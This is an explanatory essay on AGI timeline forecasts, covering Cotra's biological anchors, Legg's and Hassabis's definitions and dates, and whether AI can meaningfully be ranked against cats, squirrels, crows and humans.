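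- F is the computation the model does in a "subjective second", the time it takes to process as much as a person does in one second. Cotra's central value is 10^16, ten times her estimate for the brain, to allow for less refined designs.
- H is the horizon, the number of subjective seconds before it becomes clear whether a change to the model made it better or worse.
- P is the number of parameters, about 3 × 10^14. Cotra derived it from the ratio of computation to parameters in existing networks.
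- K and α describe how the amount of training data grows with the number of parameters.

Suppose, for simplicity, that the model needs one piece of training data per parameter and the horizon is 30 seconds. The total is 10^16 × 30 × 3 × 10^14, or about 10^32, which matches the short-horizon median. A horizon of a year, about 30 million seconds, would make the total a million times larger. Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty.

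She then estimated when a developer could afford that much computation. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, she put the chance of transformative AI at 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

### Which anchors training runs have passed

Developers of the leading models rarely disclose how much computation they use, but two rough calculations give similar results. OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020 with about 10^23 FLOP. According to Astral Codex Ten's February 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the computation in the largest training runs has since grown about 3.6 times a year. Six years of that growth gives about 2 × 10^26 FLOP. The second calculation starts from the more than 100,000 chips that OpenAI used for GPT-6 Astra. If 100,000 chips each performed 10^15 useful operations a second for 100 days, the total was about 9 × 10^26 FLOP.

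Both results are well above the 10^24 operations of a human childhood but 10 to 50 times smaller than Cotra's lifetime median. By this count, no run has reached any of her six medians.

That count is too strict because her medians are for 2020 algorithms. Better algorithms now achieve the same result with less computation, and Astral Codex Ten estimates that this efficiency grows about 3 times a year. Together, the two trends increase effective computation 10.7 times a year. At that rate, the best run of 2026 is equivalent to about 10^29 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, so AI passed the lifetime median around 2025.

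Cotra's forecast implied growth of only 3.6 times a year from both trends combined. The table shows when a developer starting from GPT-3 would reach each median at each rate, if that rate never changed.

| Anchor | At 3.6 times a year | At 10.7 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 2029 | 2025 |
| Neural network, short horizon | 2036 | 2029 |
| Genome | 2038 | 2030 |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 2041 | 2031 |
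| Neural network, long horizon | 2045 | 2034 |
| Evolution | 2052 | 2037 |

Cotra expected growth to slow, so her own dates were later than those in the middle column. The dates on the right assume that by 2037 the largest run would use more than a million times as much actual computation as in 2026, which nobody could afford unless prices fell enormously.

Cotra's main error was underestimating algorithmic progress, which she expected to be about 30% a year but was actually 200%. She relied mostly on a study of image classifiers, which found that the computation needed to match one early program fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019, halving about every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers could not work on it as directly as on a fixed test. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where most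 of the simple gains have already been made. Cotra had said that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other part of her model. Her forecasts for spending and chip prices were fairly accurate.

Nobody claims that the models of 2025 changed the world as much as the Industrial Revolution, so passing the lifetime anchor's median was not enough to produce a change that large. This supports Cotra's decision to give the anchor a weight of only 5%, but it doesn't fully refute the anchor, because 10^28 is the middle of a wide range.

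Cotra's short-horizon anchor is still possible, although Astral Codex Ten also rules it out because models can already do tasks that take people seconds and are still not AGI. That argument confuses Cotra's H, which is how long feedback takes during training, with METR's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks a trained model can complete. A model that learns mostly from predicting the next word gets feedback at once, and may still complete a task that takes a person several hours.

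### Yudkowsky's objection and the replies

Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, rejects the whole method. His essay is an imagined conversation that starts in 1988 with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who predicts strong AI for 2010. Yudkowsky agrees that people will build AGI eventually, since brains prove that the problem can be solved, but says that hardly anyone correctly predicts the timing of a new technology more than about two years ahead. He also doesn't think we can work out the date from the brain's computation, because an AI would use computation quite differently and a new approach could make the old requirement irrelevant. In 1900, for instance, no amount of extra material would have produced an aeroplane, because nobody knew how to build one.

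The effect of algorithms on Cotra's forecast supports part of this objection. If algorithms improve threefold every year, the computation needed for a fixed result falls by a factor of about 59,000 in ten years. An estimate based on the brain is therefore of little use without an equally good estimate of how fast algorithms will improve, which can't be derived from neurons.

Holden Karnofsky, who popularised Cotra's report on his blog, replies in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* that the report is meant to set limits on when AGI will arrive. He argues that training a model with as much computation as evolution used would be extremely wasteful, so if developers could soon afford even that, AGI would be unlikely to take much longer. This is a better use of the anchors than predicting a single date, but the limit is not firm, because the figure of 10^41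 counts only what nervous systems did. A developer who wanted to repeat evolution on a computer would also have to simulate the oceans, predators and food around them.

Astral Codex Ten finds that Yudkowsky was right about the direction of Cotra's error but not about its cause. He expected AGI before 2050, either because existing methods would succeed quickly or because someone would invent better ones. By February 2026 no new approach had replaced deep learning, and progress had mostly followed the smooth trends that Cotra relied on. With corrected growth rates, a later version of her model gives 2030. Astral Codex Ten adds that removing every anchor except a human brain with a horizon of hours to days barely changes her result, because the high and low anchors roughly cancel out. It leaves open whether this reflects a sound method or luck.

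Even a correct anchor would measure only one resource. More training computation would not by itself give deployed models the long-term memory they lack.

### Present forecasts and what they predict

Forecasters now rely less on biology, but many of their dates differ because they are predicting different things. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, distinguishes minimal AGI from full AGI, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. Minimal AGI can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. Full AGI covers the whole range of human thought, including exceptional work such as new scientific theories and symphonies. He gave minimal AGI a 50% chance by 2028 and expected full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI.

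To pass Legg's test for minimal AGI, a system must first complete a large set of typical human tasks. Teams of people then spend months looking for one it can't do, with full access to its inner workings. In Patel's 2023 interview, *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, Legg said that existing tests of language models left out the kind of memory that lies between what has just happened and long-established knowledge. GPT-5 later scored zero on a similar ability, and the teams would quickly find this weakness in a newer system that still lacked it.

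In September 2026 Legg was still "comfortable" with 50% and thought it premature to say that AGI had arrived, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. Inc. Russia reported after November's mathematical results that he had raised the figure to 65%. This report is second-hand and doesn't specify whether he meant minimal AGI, as he did with his earlier 50%. It also gives the deadline as "before 2028", which is 13 months from the start of December 2026, whereas the end of 2028 is 25 months away. If Legg meant minimal AGI, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis is only indirect evidence for the increase, because most people never prove theorems and such an exceptional achievement belongs to full AGI.

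Hassabis was using a more demanding definition of AGI than Legg when he said in January 2026 that it was five to ten years away, so his forecast seemed much more cautious. He wanted a system with all human cognitive abilities, which could produce a theory like Einstein's general relativity or a new style of art as Picasso did, and he added the physical skill of an athlete. *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* (Marcus, 2026) quotes the definition in full.

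| Forecaster | What has to exist | When |
|---|---|---|
| Legg | Minimal AGI: the cognitive tasks most people typically do | 50% by 2028; reportedly 65% since November 2026 |
| Legg | Full AGI: everything human minds can do | Three to six years after minimal AGI |
| Hassabis, January 2026 | All human cognitive abilities at their highest level, plus physical skill | 2031 to 2036 |
| Hassabis, October 2026 | AGI | 2028 or 2029 |
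| Cotra, 2020 | A model that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution | 50% by 2052 |

If minimal AGI arrives in 2028, Legg's full AGI follows between 2031 and 2034, within Hassabis's range from January. The two men appeared to be three to eight years apart, but almost all of that difference came from using "AGI" to mean two things. Metaculus, a forecasting site, has separate questions for "weakly general" AI and a stricter "general" AI. The stricter question requires the system to assemble a complicated model car, so someone who expects slow progress in robotics has to give it a later date, even if they think AI will soon do everything else.

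Most of the difference between Cotra's date and recent ones comes from what forecasters have learned about computation and algorithms since 2020, since the later version of her model moved to around 2030 when only the growth rates changed. Different definitions account for some of the gap, because a minimal AGI might take years to transform the economy.

Hassabis's forecasts are harder to interpret. By late spring he had moved to 2030, give or take a year, and in October he said AGI was two to three years away, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). AI agents had improved a great deal in the meantime, which is a good reason to choose an earlier date. But if he still requires AGI to have the abilities of an Einstein and an athlete, he now expects full AGI earlier than Legg does. If he has dropped some of those requirements, part of the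 change in his forecast comes from a looser definition. He has also acknowledged that he uses urgent language partly to make governments and the public take AI seriously.

Marcus accepts Hassabis's January definition of AGI but still expects no AGI this decade. They disagree about how fast the missing abilities will arrive, and a shared definition does not resolve that.

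## Ranking AI beside cats, squirrels and crows

Hassabis and LeCun have both compared AI with a house cat and judged the cat to be ahead. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trying actions and receiving rewards, makes a similar comparison with a squirrel. Each has in mind an ability that the animal has and the AI lacks, though none of them thinks a cat or a squirrel could do what ChatGPT does. They don't all mean the same ability.

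### What Hassabis and LeCun said about cats

In July 2024 Hassabis told Tony Blair, the former British prime minister, "We're still not even at cat intelligence yet, as a general system". Tom's Hardware reported the remark under the headline *Current AIs only have the IQ level of a cat* (2024), although Hassabis had placed AI below the cat. He also said that AI already beat the best people at some games, and he saw planning, memory, tool use and asking good questions as the main hurdles.

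Agents have since become much better at planning and using tools, but memory is still a problem. Hassabis listed it again in an April 2026 interview, along with continual learning and unreliable reasoning, according to Tom's Guide. A cat that learns which neighbour feeds it will go back the next week, but a model with frozen weights can use what it learned in an earlier session only if that information was saved and is given to it again.

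LeCun has compared AI with cats since at least February 2023, when he wrote that it would have to reach the level of cats and dogs before it reached human level. Language Log's *LLM vs. a cat?* (2024) quotes the numbers he added a year later. A cat's brain has about 800 million neurons with some 2,000 synapses each, or 1.6 trillion synapses in all. That is close to the leaked figure of 1.8 trillion parameters for GPT-4, which Liu compared with a honeybee. LeCun asked why a system the size of a cat's brain was not as smart as a cat, and concluded that "something conceptually big" was missing.

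His conclusion may be right, but the numbers don't support it, because synapses and parameters aren't equivalent, whether the animal is a cat or a honeybee. A reader of Language Log adds that much of a cat's brain has to control its heartbeat and coordinate its legs, while an LLM can use all its parameters for text.

LeCun was more specific in a 2024 interview (Fridman, in *Transcript for Yann Lecun*), naming four abilities that animals and people have and that LLMs had at most in a primitive form: understanding the physical world, lasting memory, reasoning and planning. The objections about reasoning and planning look much weaker now. A system that contributes key steps to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis is reasoning by any ordinary standard, and GPT-6 Astra planned its moves in games that were new to it.

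In November 2026, Elon Musk described the Riemann proof as the arrival of superintelligence. LeCun's reply was mostly about physical skill. He said that no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old can do without training, and added, "And let's not talk about cats", according to NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026). By then LeCun had left Meta for his own start-up, AMI, which builds what he calls world models (Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*).

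### Sutton's squirrel and Karpathy's ghosts

Sutton cares less about physical skill than about how an animal learns. In a September 2025 interview (Patel, in *Richard Sutton*), he describes life as an endless stream of sensations, actions and rewards. An intelligent agent changes its actions to get more reward from the stream. Its knowledge is also about the stream, for example that a branch bends when pushed, so it can check that knowledge against what happens next and correct it.

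In Sutton's view, an LLM instead learns what a person wrote in a given situation. It predicts words, but an unexpected answer from a user does not change it. Patel objected that models do detect their mistakes in the middle of a problem and start again. Both are right, since models do learn in context, but this does not change their parameters. Astra's games now make Sutton's contrast less sharp. Astra pressed keys, observed the results and improved, which is learning from experience in his sense, except that it retained nothing afterwards.

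In the same interview he said, "If we understood a squirrel, I think we'd be almost all the way there", meaning almost all the way to understanding human intelligence, with language as "a small veneer". People have since repeated this as if he had said that a machine with a squirrel's mind would be nearly human, which is a different claim. Such a machine could not read a contract, and someone who understood squirrels completely might still not know how to build the machine.

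Sutton defends the remark by stressing what people share with other animals. On a 2026 podcast, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an interviewer objected that squirrels cannot prove theorems. Sutton answered that squirrels can do things people can't, that they use abstractions too and always find a way into a bird feeder, and that people differ from other animals only in degree. A small difference in the brain may well have made language possible, but a small difference can have large effects. The argument that older abilities must be the larger part of intelligence resembles Brooks's argument from evolutionary time.

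Andrej Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI, answered Sutton within days in *Animals vs Ghosts* (2025). He agrees that a single algorithm able to learn everything from experience would be a huge breakthrough, but doubts that one exists. People usually cite AlphaZero and animals as proof that it could. AlphaZero is a program that taught itself the board game Go without human examples, but Go is a small closed world. As for animals, Karpathy denies that they learn from scratch. A newborn zebra runs after its mother within an hour, which it could not do if it had to discover running by twitching its muscles at random.

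Evolution therefore did most of the zebra's training before it was born. Engineers can't rerun evolution, so they first train their networks on internet text, a step Karpathy calls "our crappy evolution". The result, which he calls a ghost, is an imperfect copy of what people have written and has no body or childhood.

Patel pointed out a weakness in the analogy when he interviewed Karpathy a few weeks later (Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy*). Human DNA holds about three gigabytes by his count, and a brain has at least 100 trillion synapses, so there is no more than one bit for every 4,000 synapses. DNA must therefore contain something closer to a method for growing a brain and learning with it than a finished brain, whereas training on text also fills a model with facts. Karpathy accepted much of this. He thinks the facts may even hold models back, and would like to strip them out and keep a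 "cognitive core" that can solve problems. This is close to the compact intelligence that Bach wants.

The ghost comparison may also explain why AI is jagged. In *The space of minds*, Karpathy argues that an animal faces many different dangers and dies if it mishandles any of them, which pushes it towards general competence. A model faces no such penalty for miscounting the letters in "strawberry", so its abilities depend on what its developers trained and rewarded. This is plausible, although an animal only has to survive the dangers of its own habitat.

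If Karpathy is right, AI does not have to follow LeCun's sequence from cat to dog to human, just as aircraft never passed through a stage of flying as well as a sparrow. Karpathy leaves open whether ghosts will become more like animals or stay as different from them as planes are from birds.

### Moravec's paradox and recent robots

Moravec's paradox is that tasks people find hard are often easy for machines, and the reverse. It is most striking in everyday physical tasks. LeCun's example is that LLMs can pass the bar exam, but no machine can learn in one go to clear the table and fill the dishwasher, as a ten-year-old can.

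Moravec argued that seeing and moving only feel easy because evolution perfected them over an immense time. LeCun's more technical explanation is that video is harder to predict than text. A language model chooses among a fixed list of perhaps 100,000 words and word parts, so it can give each one a probability. Listing a probability for every possible video frame is impossible, because even a tiny grey picture of 100 by 100 pixels with 256 shades has about 10^24,000 possible versions. Most of the differences between them, such as the exact texture of a carpet, also don't matter to someone crossing the room.

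His remedy is to predict a summary of the picture instead of the picture itself:

1. One network turns a video into a list of numbers that describes it.
2. A second, usually identical, network does the same for a version with parts missing.
3. A third network learns to predict the full version's numbers from those of the damaged one. It never has to reconstruct the carpet.
4. To control a robot, a further network predicts how the numbers will change after a given action. The robot tries out several series of actions in this way and carries out the one that should end closest to the goal.

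A system that can do the last step has a world model in LeCun's sense. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* cites V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in June 2025, as a technical example. Meta trained it on more than a million hours of video and then on about 62 hours of recordings of robot arms. In two laboratories that were not in its training data, it picked up a cup or a box and put it down elsewhere in 65% to 80% of attempts. That is real progress on a task that is hard for machines according to Moravec's paradox, because 62 hours is very little robot experience. But the researchers had to give the system pictures of the intermediate steps, and it still failed in 20% to 35% of attempts, which is too often for a household chore.

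By contrast, a 2025 study by researchers at Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, found that over 56.7 million miles its cars had about 85% fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers in the same areas. The company was assessing itself, and its cars keep to places and conditions it has prepared for. LeCun's complaint in November 2026 was about "level-5" driving, which means driving anywhere a person could. A machine may be safer than people in several cities and still be unable to do that. Robots may have improved since, but the two measurements together suggest that the paradox is now more about breadth and speed of learning than about what machines can do at all.

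The paradox is a list of tasks on which people and machines differ rather than a law, and the list changes as machines learn to do more of them. Recognising a face or a spoken word was a standard example of something a toddler could do and a computer couldn't, until neural networks learned to do both.

### What a child and a model learn from

LeCun also compares how much data LLMs and children take in. He told Fridman that an LLM's training text would take a person 170,000 years to read at eight hours a day, but that a four-year-old has taken in far more data through the eyes. He estimates the child's total by multiplying 16,000 waking hours by the rate at which the optic nerve carries information. The result depends heavily on that rate, and he has used at least two. The Vietnamese article *“Bố già AI” bác bỏ khả năng AI thông minh ngang con người* gives a rate ten times lower, and Xataka's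 *El gran baño de realidad de Yann LeCun* quotes a larger amount of text.

| Text the model trains on | Size of the text | Rate of the optic nerve | What the child has seen by age four | Child's data compared with the model's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 trillion tokens, 2 bytes each | 20 terabytes | 20 megabytes a second | About 1,000 terabytes | 50 times as much |
| 20 trillion tokens, 3 bytes each | 60 terabytes | 2 megabytes a second | About 100 terabytes | 1.7 times as much |
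| 30 trillion tokens, at the same 3 bytes | 90 terabytes | 2 megabytes a second | About 100 terabytes | 1.1 times as much |

A token is a word or part of a word. The child's lead shrinks to almost nothing from the top row to the bottom row, so the figures can't show that models are trained on too little data.

If we count only language, a large language model receives far more data than a young child. The organisers of BabyLM, a contest for training language models on small amounts of text, estimate that a child hears two to seven million words a year, or 8 to 28 million by the age of four. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, or about 11 trillion words, which is between 400,000 and 1.4 million times as many.

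This comparison leaves out too much to prove that models learn terribly slowly. Unlike the model, the child sees the dog while hearing the word, can point at it and ask, and started with a brain that evolution had prepared. Training also gives the model knowledge of chemistry, contract law and dozens of languages, which no four-year-old has, so the two have not learned the same thing from their different amounts of data.

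Counting bytes can overstate how much a child learns from seeing, since an hour of looking at a bedroom wall delivers as many bytes as an hour at the zoo. Fridman objected that language is already compressed, since a sentence such as "glass breaks when it falls" sums up many observations. Children born blind miss nearly all the data in LeCun's calculation, yet they still learn to talk, reason and find their way around. They do touch things and move, which suggests that acting on the world matters more than the amount of visual data.

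### What crows did with stones and water

Animal researchers have long had to separate understanding from habit and luck, but writers who rank AI below animals rarely hold AI and animals to the same standard. Hackaday's *Why LLMs Are Less Intelligent Than Crows* uses the same Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory as *A Definition of AGI*. The Hackaday article claims that LLMs show no reasoning and cannot reliably add two numbers. GPT-5's scores in *A Definition of AGI* contradict this, with full marks in mathematics and 7 points out of 10 for reasoning. The article is right that, after training, a model retains nothing new outside its context.

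The argument that crows are intelligent is stronger than the argument that LLMs are not. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (Pothos and Widdows, 2025) cites evidence that crows and their relatives solve problems about as well as chimpanzees. Pothos and Widdows would not call an individual pigeon intelligent for flying home over 100 km, or a leopard for timing its leap, because evolution gave those skills to the whole species. By that reasoning, a cat's jump onto a shelf is little evidence of that cat's intelligence.

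A crow that solves a problem it wouldn't meet in the wild is more informative. In 2014 Sarah Jelbert and colleagues gave wild-caught New Caledonian crows a version of Aesop's fable in which a thirsty crow drops stones into a jug to raise the water. Food floated on water in a tube, too low for the crows to reach. The crows had already learned to drop stones, so the researchers tested how well they chose between two options that differed in one property.

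| Choice | What brings the food closer | Did the crows learn or prefer it? |
|---|---|---|
| A tube of water or a tube of sand | Water | Yes |
| Objects that sink or objects that float | Sinking objects | Yes |
| Solid objects or hollow ones | Solid objects | Yes |
| A high water level or a low one | The high level | Yes |
| A narrow tube or a wide one | The narrow tube | No |
| Two tubes, one of which has a hidden connection to the food | The connected tube | No |

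The crows took account of an object's weight but not a tube's width, so they had not grasped displacement in general. They also had many trials, so they could have learned during the test which choice brought a reward. Stefano Ghirlanda and Johan Lind reanalysed such experiments in 2017 and concluded that they showed trial-and-error learning but no understanding of causes.

A written version would be useless for an LLM, which has read Aesop. A fair one would need several changes:

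1. The model sees the tubes through a camera or in a simulation, so that no description gives away which property matters.
2. The tester provides a reliable command for dropping an object. The crows had practised this, and a clumsy gripper should not count as poor understanding.
3. In some trials the simulated liquid behaves unusually, for instance by rising more for hollow objects. A model that only remembers the fable will then choose wrongly and has to learn from the result.
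4. The model gets as many attempts as the crows, and the tester reports its first choices separately from its later ones.
5. The tester repeats everything a week later, once with the model's notes and once without.

Given its success in ARC-AGI-3, Astra might well do better than the crows on most of this, but without notes it would have to start the last part again from scratch.

### The case against a single line

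Musk took one great result as proof of superintelligence, and LeCun answered with a list of failures. Chilson and Schwitzgebel, two philosophers at the University of California, Riverside, would reject both arguments. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), they criticize the view of intelligence that they think both arguments rest on, which they call the linear model.

The linear model puts every intelligent being on one scale, with chess programs near the bottom, people and AGI level with each other somewhere above them, and superintelligence at the top. If the model were right, a mistake no person would make, such as confusing a strawberry with a toy poodle, would place a system well below us, and a brilliant proof would place it above us.

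Chilson and Schwitzgebel propose a nonlinear model instead. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and call it more general the wider the range of goals and environments. Legg and Hutter's definition is similar, but they add everything up into one weighted total. Chilson and Schwitzgebel say any choice of weights would be arbitrary, because there are too many goals and environments and no correct way to sort or count them.

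Invented scores out of ten show what they mean.

| | Physical tasks | Lasting learning | Language and mathematics | Average, equal weights | Average, language and mathematics count for half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 8 | 6 | 0 | 4.7 | 3.5 |
| AI model | 2 | 1 | 9 | 4.0 | 5.3 |
| Human adult | 7 | 9 | 7 | 7.7 | 7.5 |

Changing only the weights moves the cat from above the model to below it. Hassabis's comparison "as a general system" depends on such weights, which he did not specify.

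They call human intelligence "familiar" and AI "strange". An intelligence is familiar to the extent that it behaves like us or works like us internally. Octopuses are stranger than dogs, and AI is stranger than both. A strange intelligence should fail in ways we don't expect, so one absurd error does not show that it lacks general intelligence, just as we don't conclude that people can't think because they fall for optical illusions. A machine's high IQ score, like the bar exam result that Mitchell discusses, is also weak evidence of wider ability.

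Their main example is image classifiers. Researchers can alter a photograph so slightly that no person notices, and the program then names the wrong object. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues showed in 2019 that the programs were responding consistently to real patterns in the data that people cannot see. Critics had taken the errors as proof that the programs had understood nothing.

The comparison with illusions has a limit. Someone who sees two equal lines as different can measure them, accept the result and remember it. A classifier cannot do this, and a frozen model can do it only until the conversation ends. The argument also applies only to isolated failures, such as miscounting letters, which affects few goals. Being unable to retain what it learns affects a system in nearly every job that lasts longer than a day, so it makes the system less general by Chilson and Schwitzgebel's own definition.

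### Whether "human-level" still means anything

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call the human standard shifting, vague and hard to justify. They argue that people moved it after machines mastered chess, that nobody knows how to weigh strengths against weaknesses, and that it treats whatever humans happen to do well as what matters. They would drop the sequence of narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence, because they see general intelligence as a matter of range rather than something a system simply has or lacks.

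"Human-level" still has a clear meaning for a named task and a named group of people, such as translating letters as well as the average professional. It can also have one for a set of tasks if a system must reach the human level in every one, as in Legg's minimal AGI. This criterion needs no single score, so the objection about weights does not apply. The choice of tasks still favours people, but that is reasonable when the question is whether a machine can replace a person.

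A defender of ranking can also point out that many comparisons give the same result under any reasonable choice of weights. The adult in the table ranks first unless a single column gets more than about 70% of the total weight. The choice matters much only when each side is far ahead at something, as with a cat and an LLM. Even then, we don't need a theory of intelligence to rank them for a stated purpose, such as catching mice, which the cat does better.

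The best reply draws on Chilson and Schwitzgebel's own point that a single scale loses a great deal of information to the extent that abilities are only weakly correlated. Krakauer's work on the g factor found that abilities are strongly correlated among AI models, so one number can rank models against one another fairly well. This does not help compare models with animals, because nobody has given a cat, a crow and an LLM the same broad set of tests.
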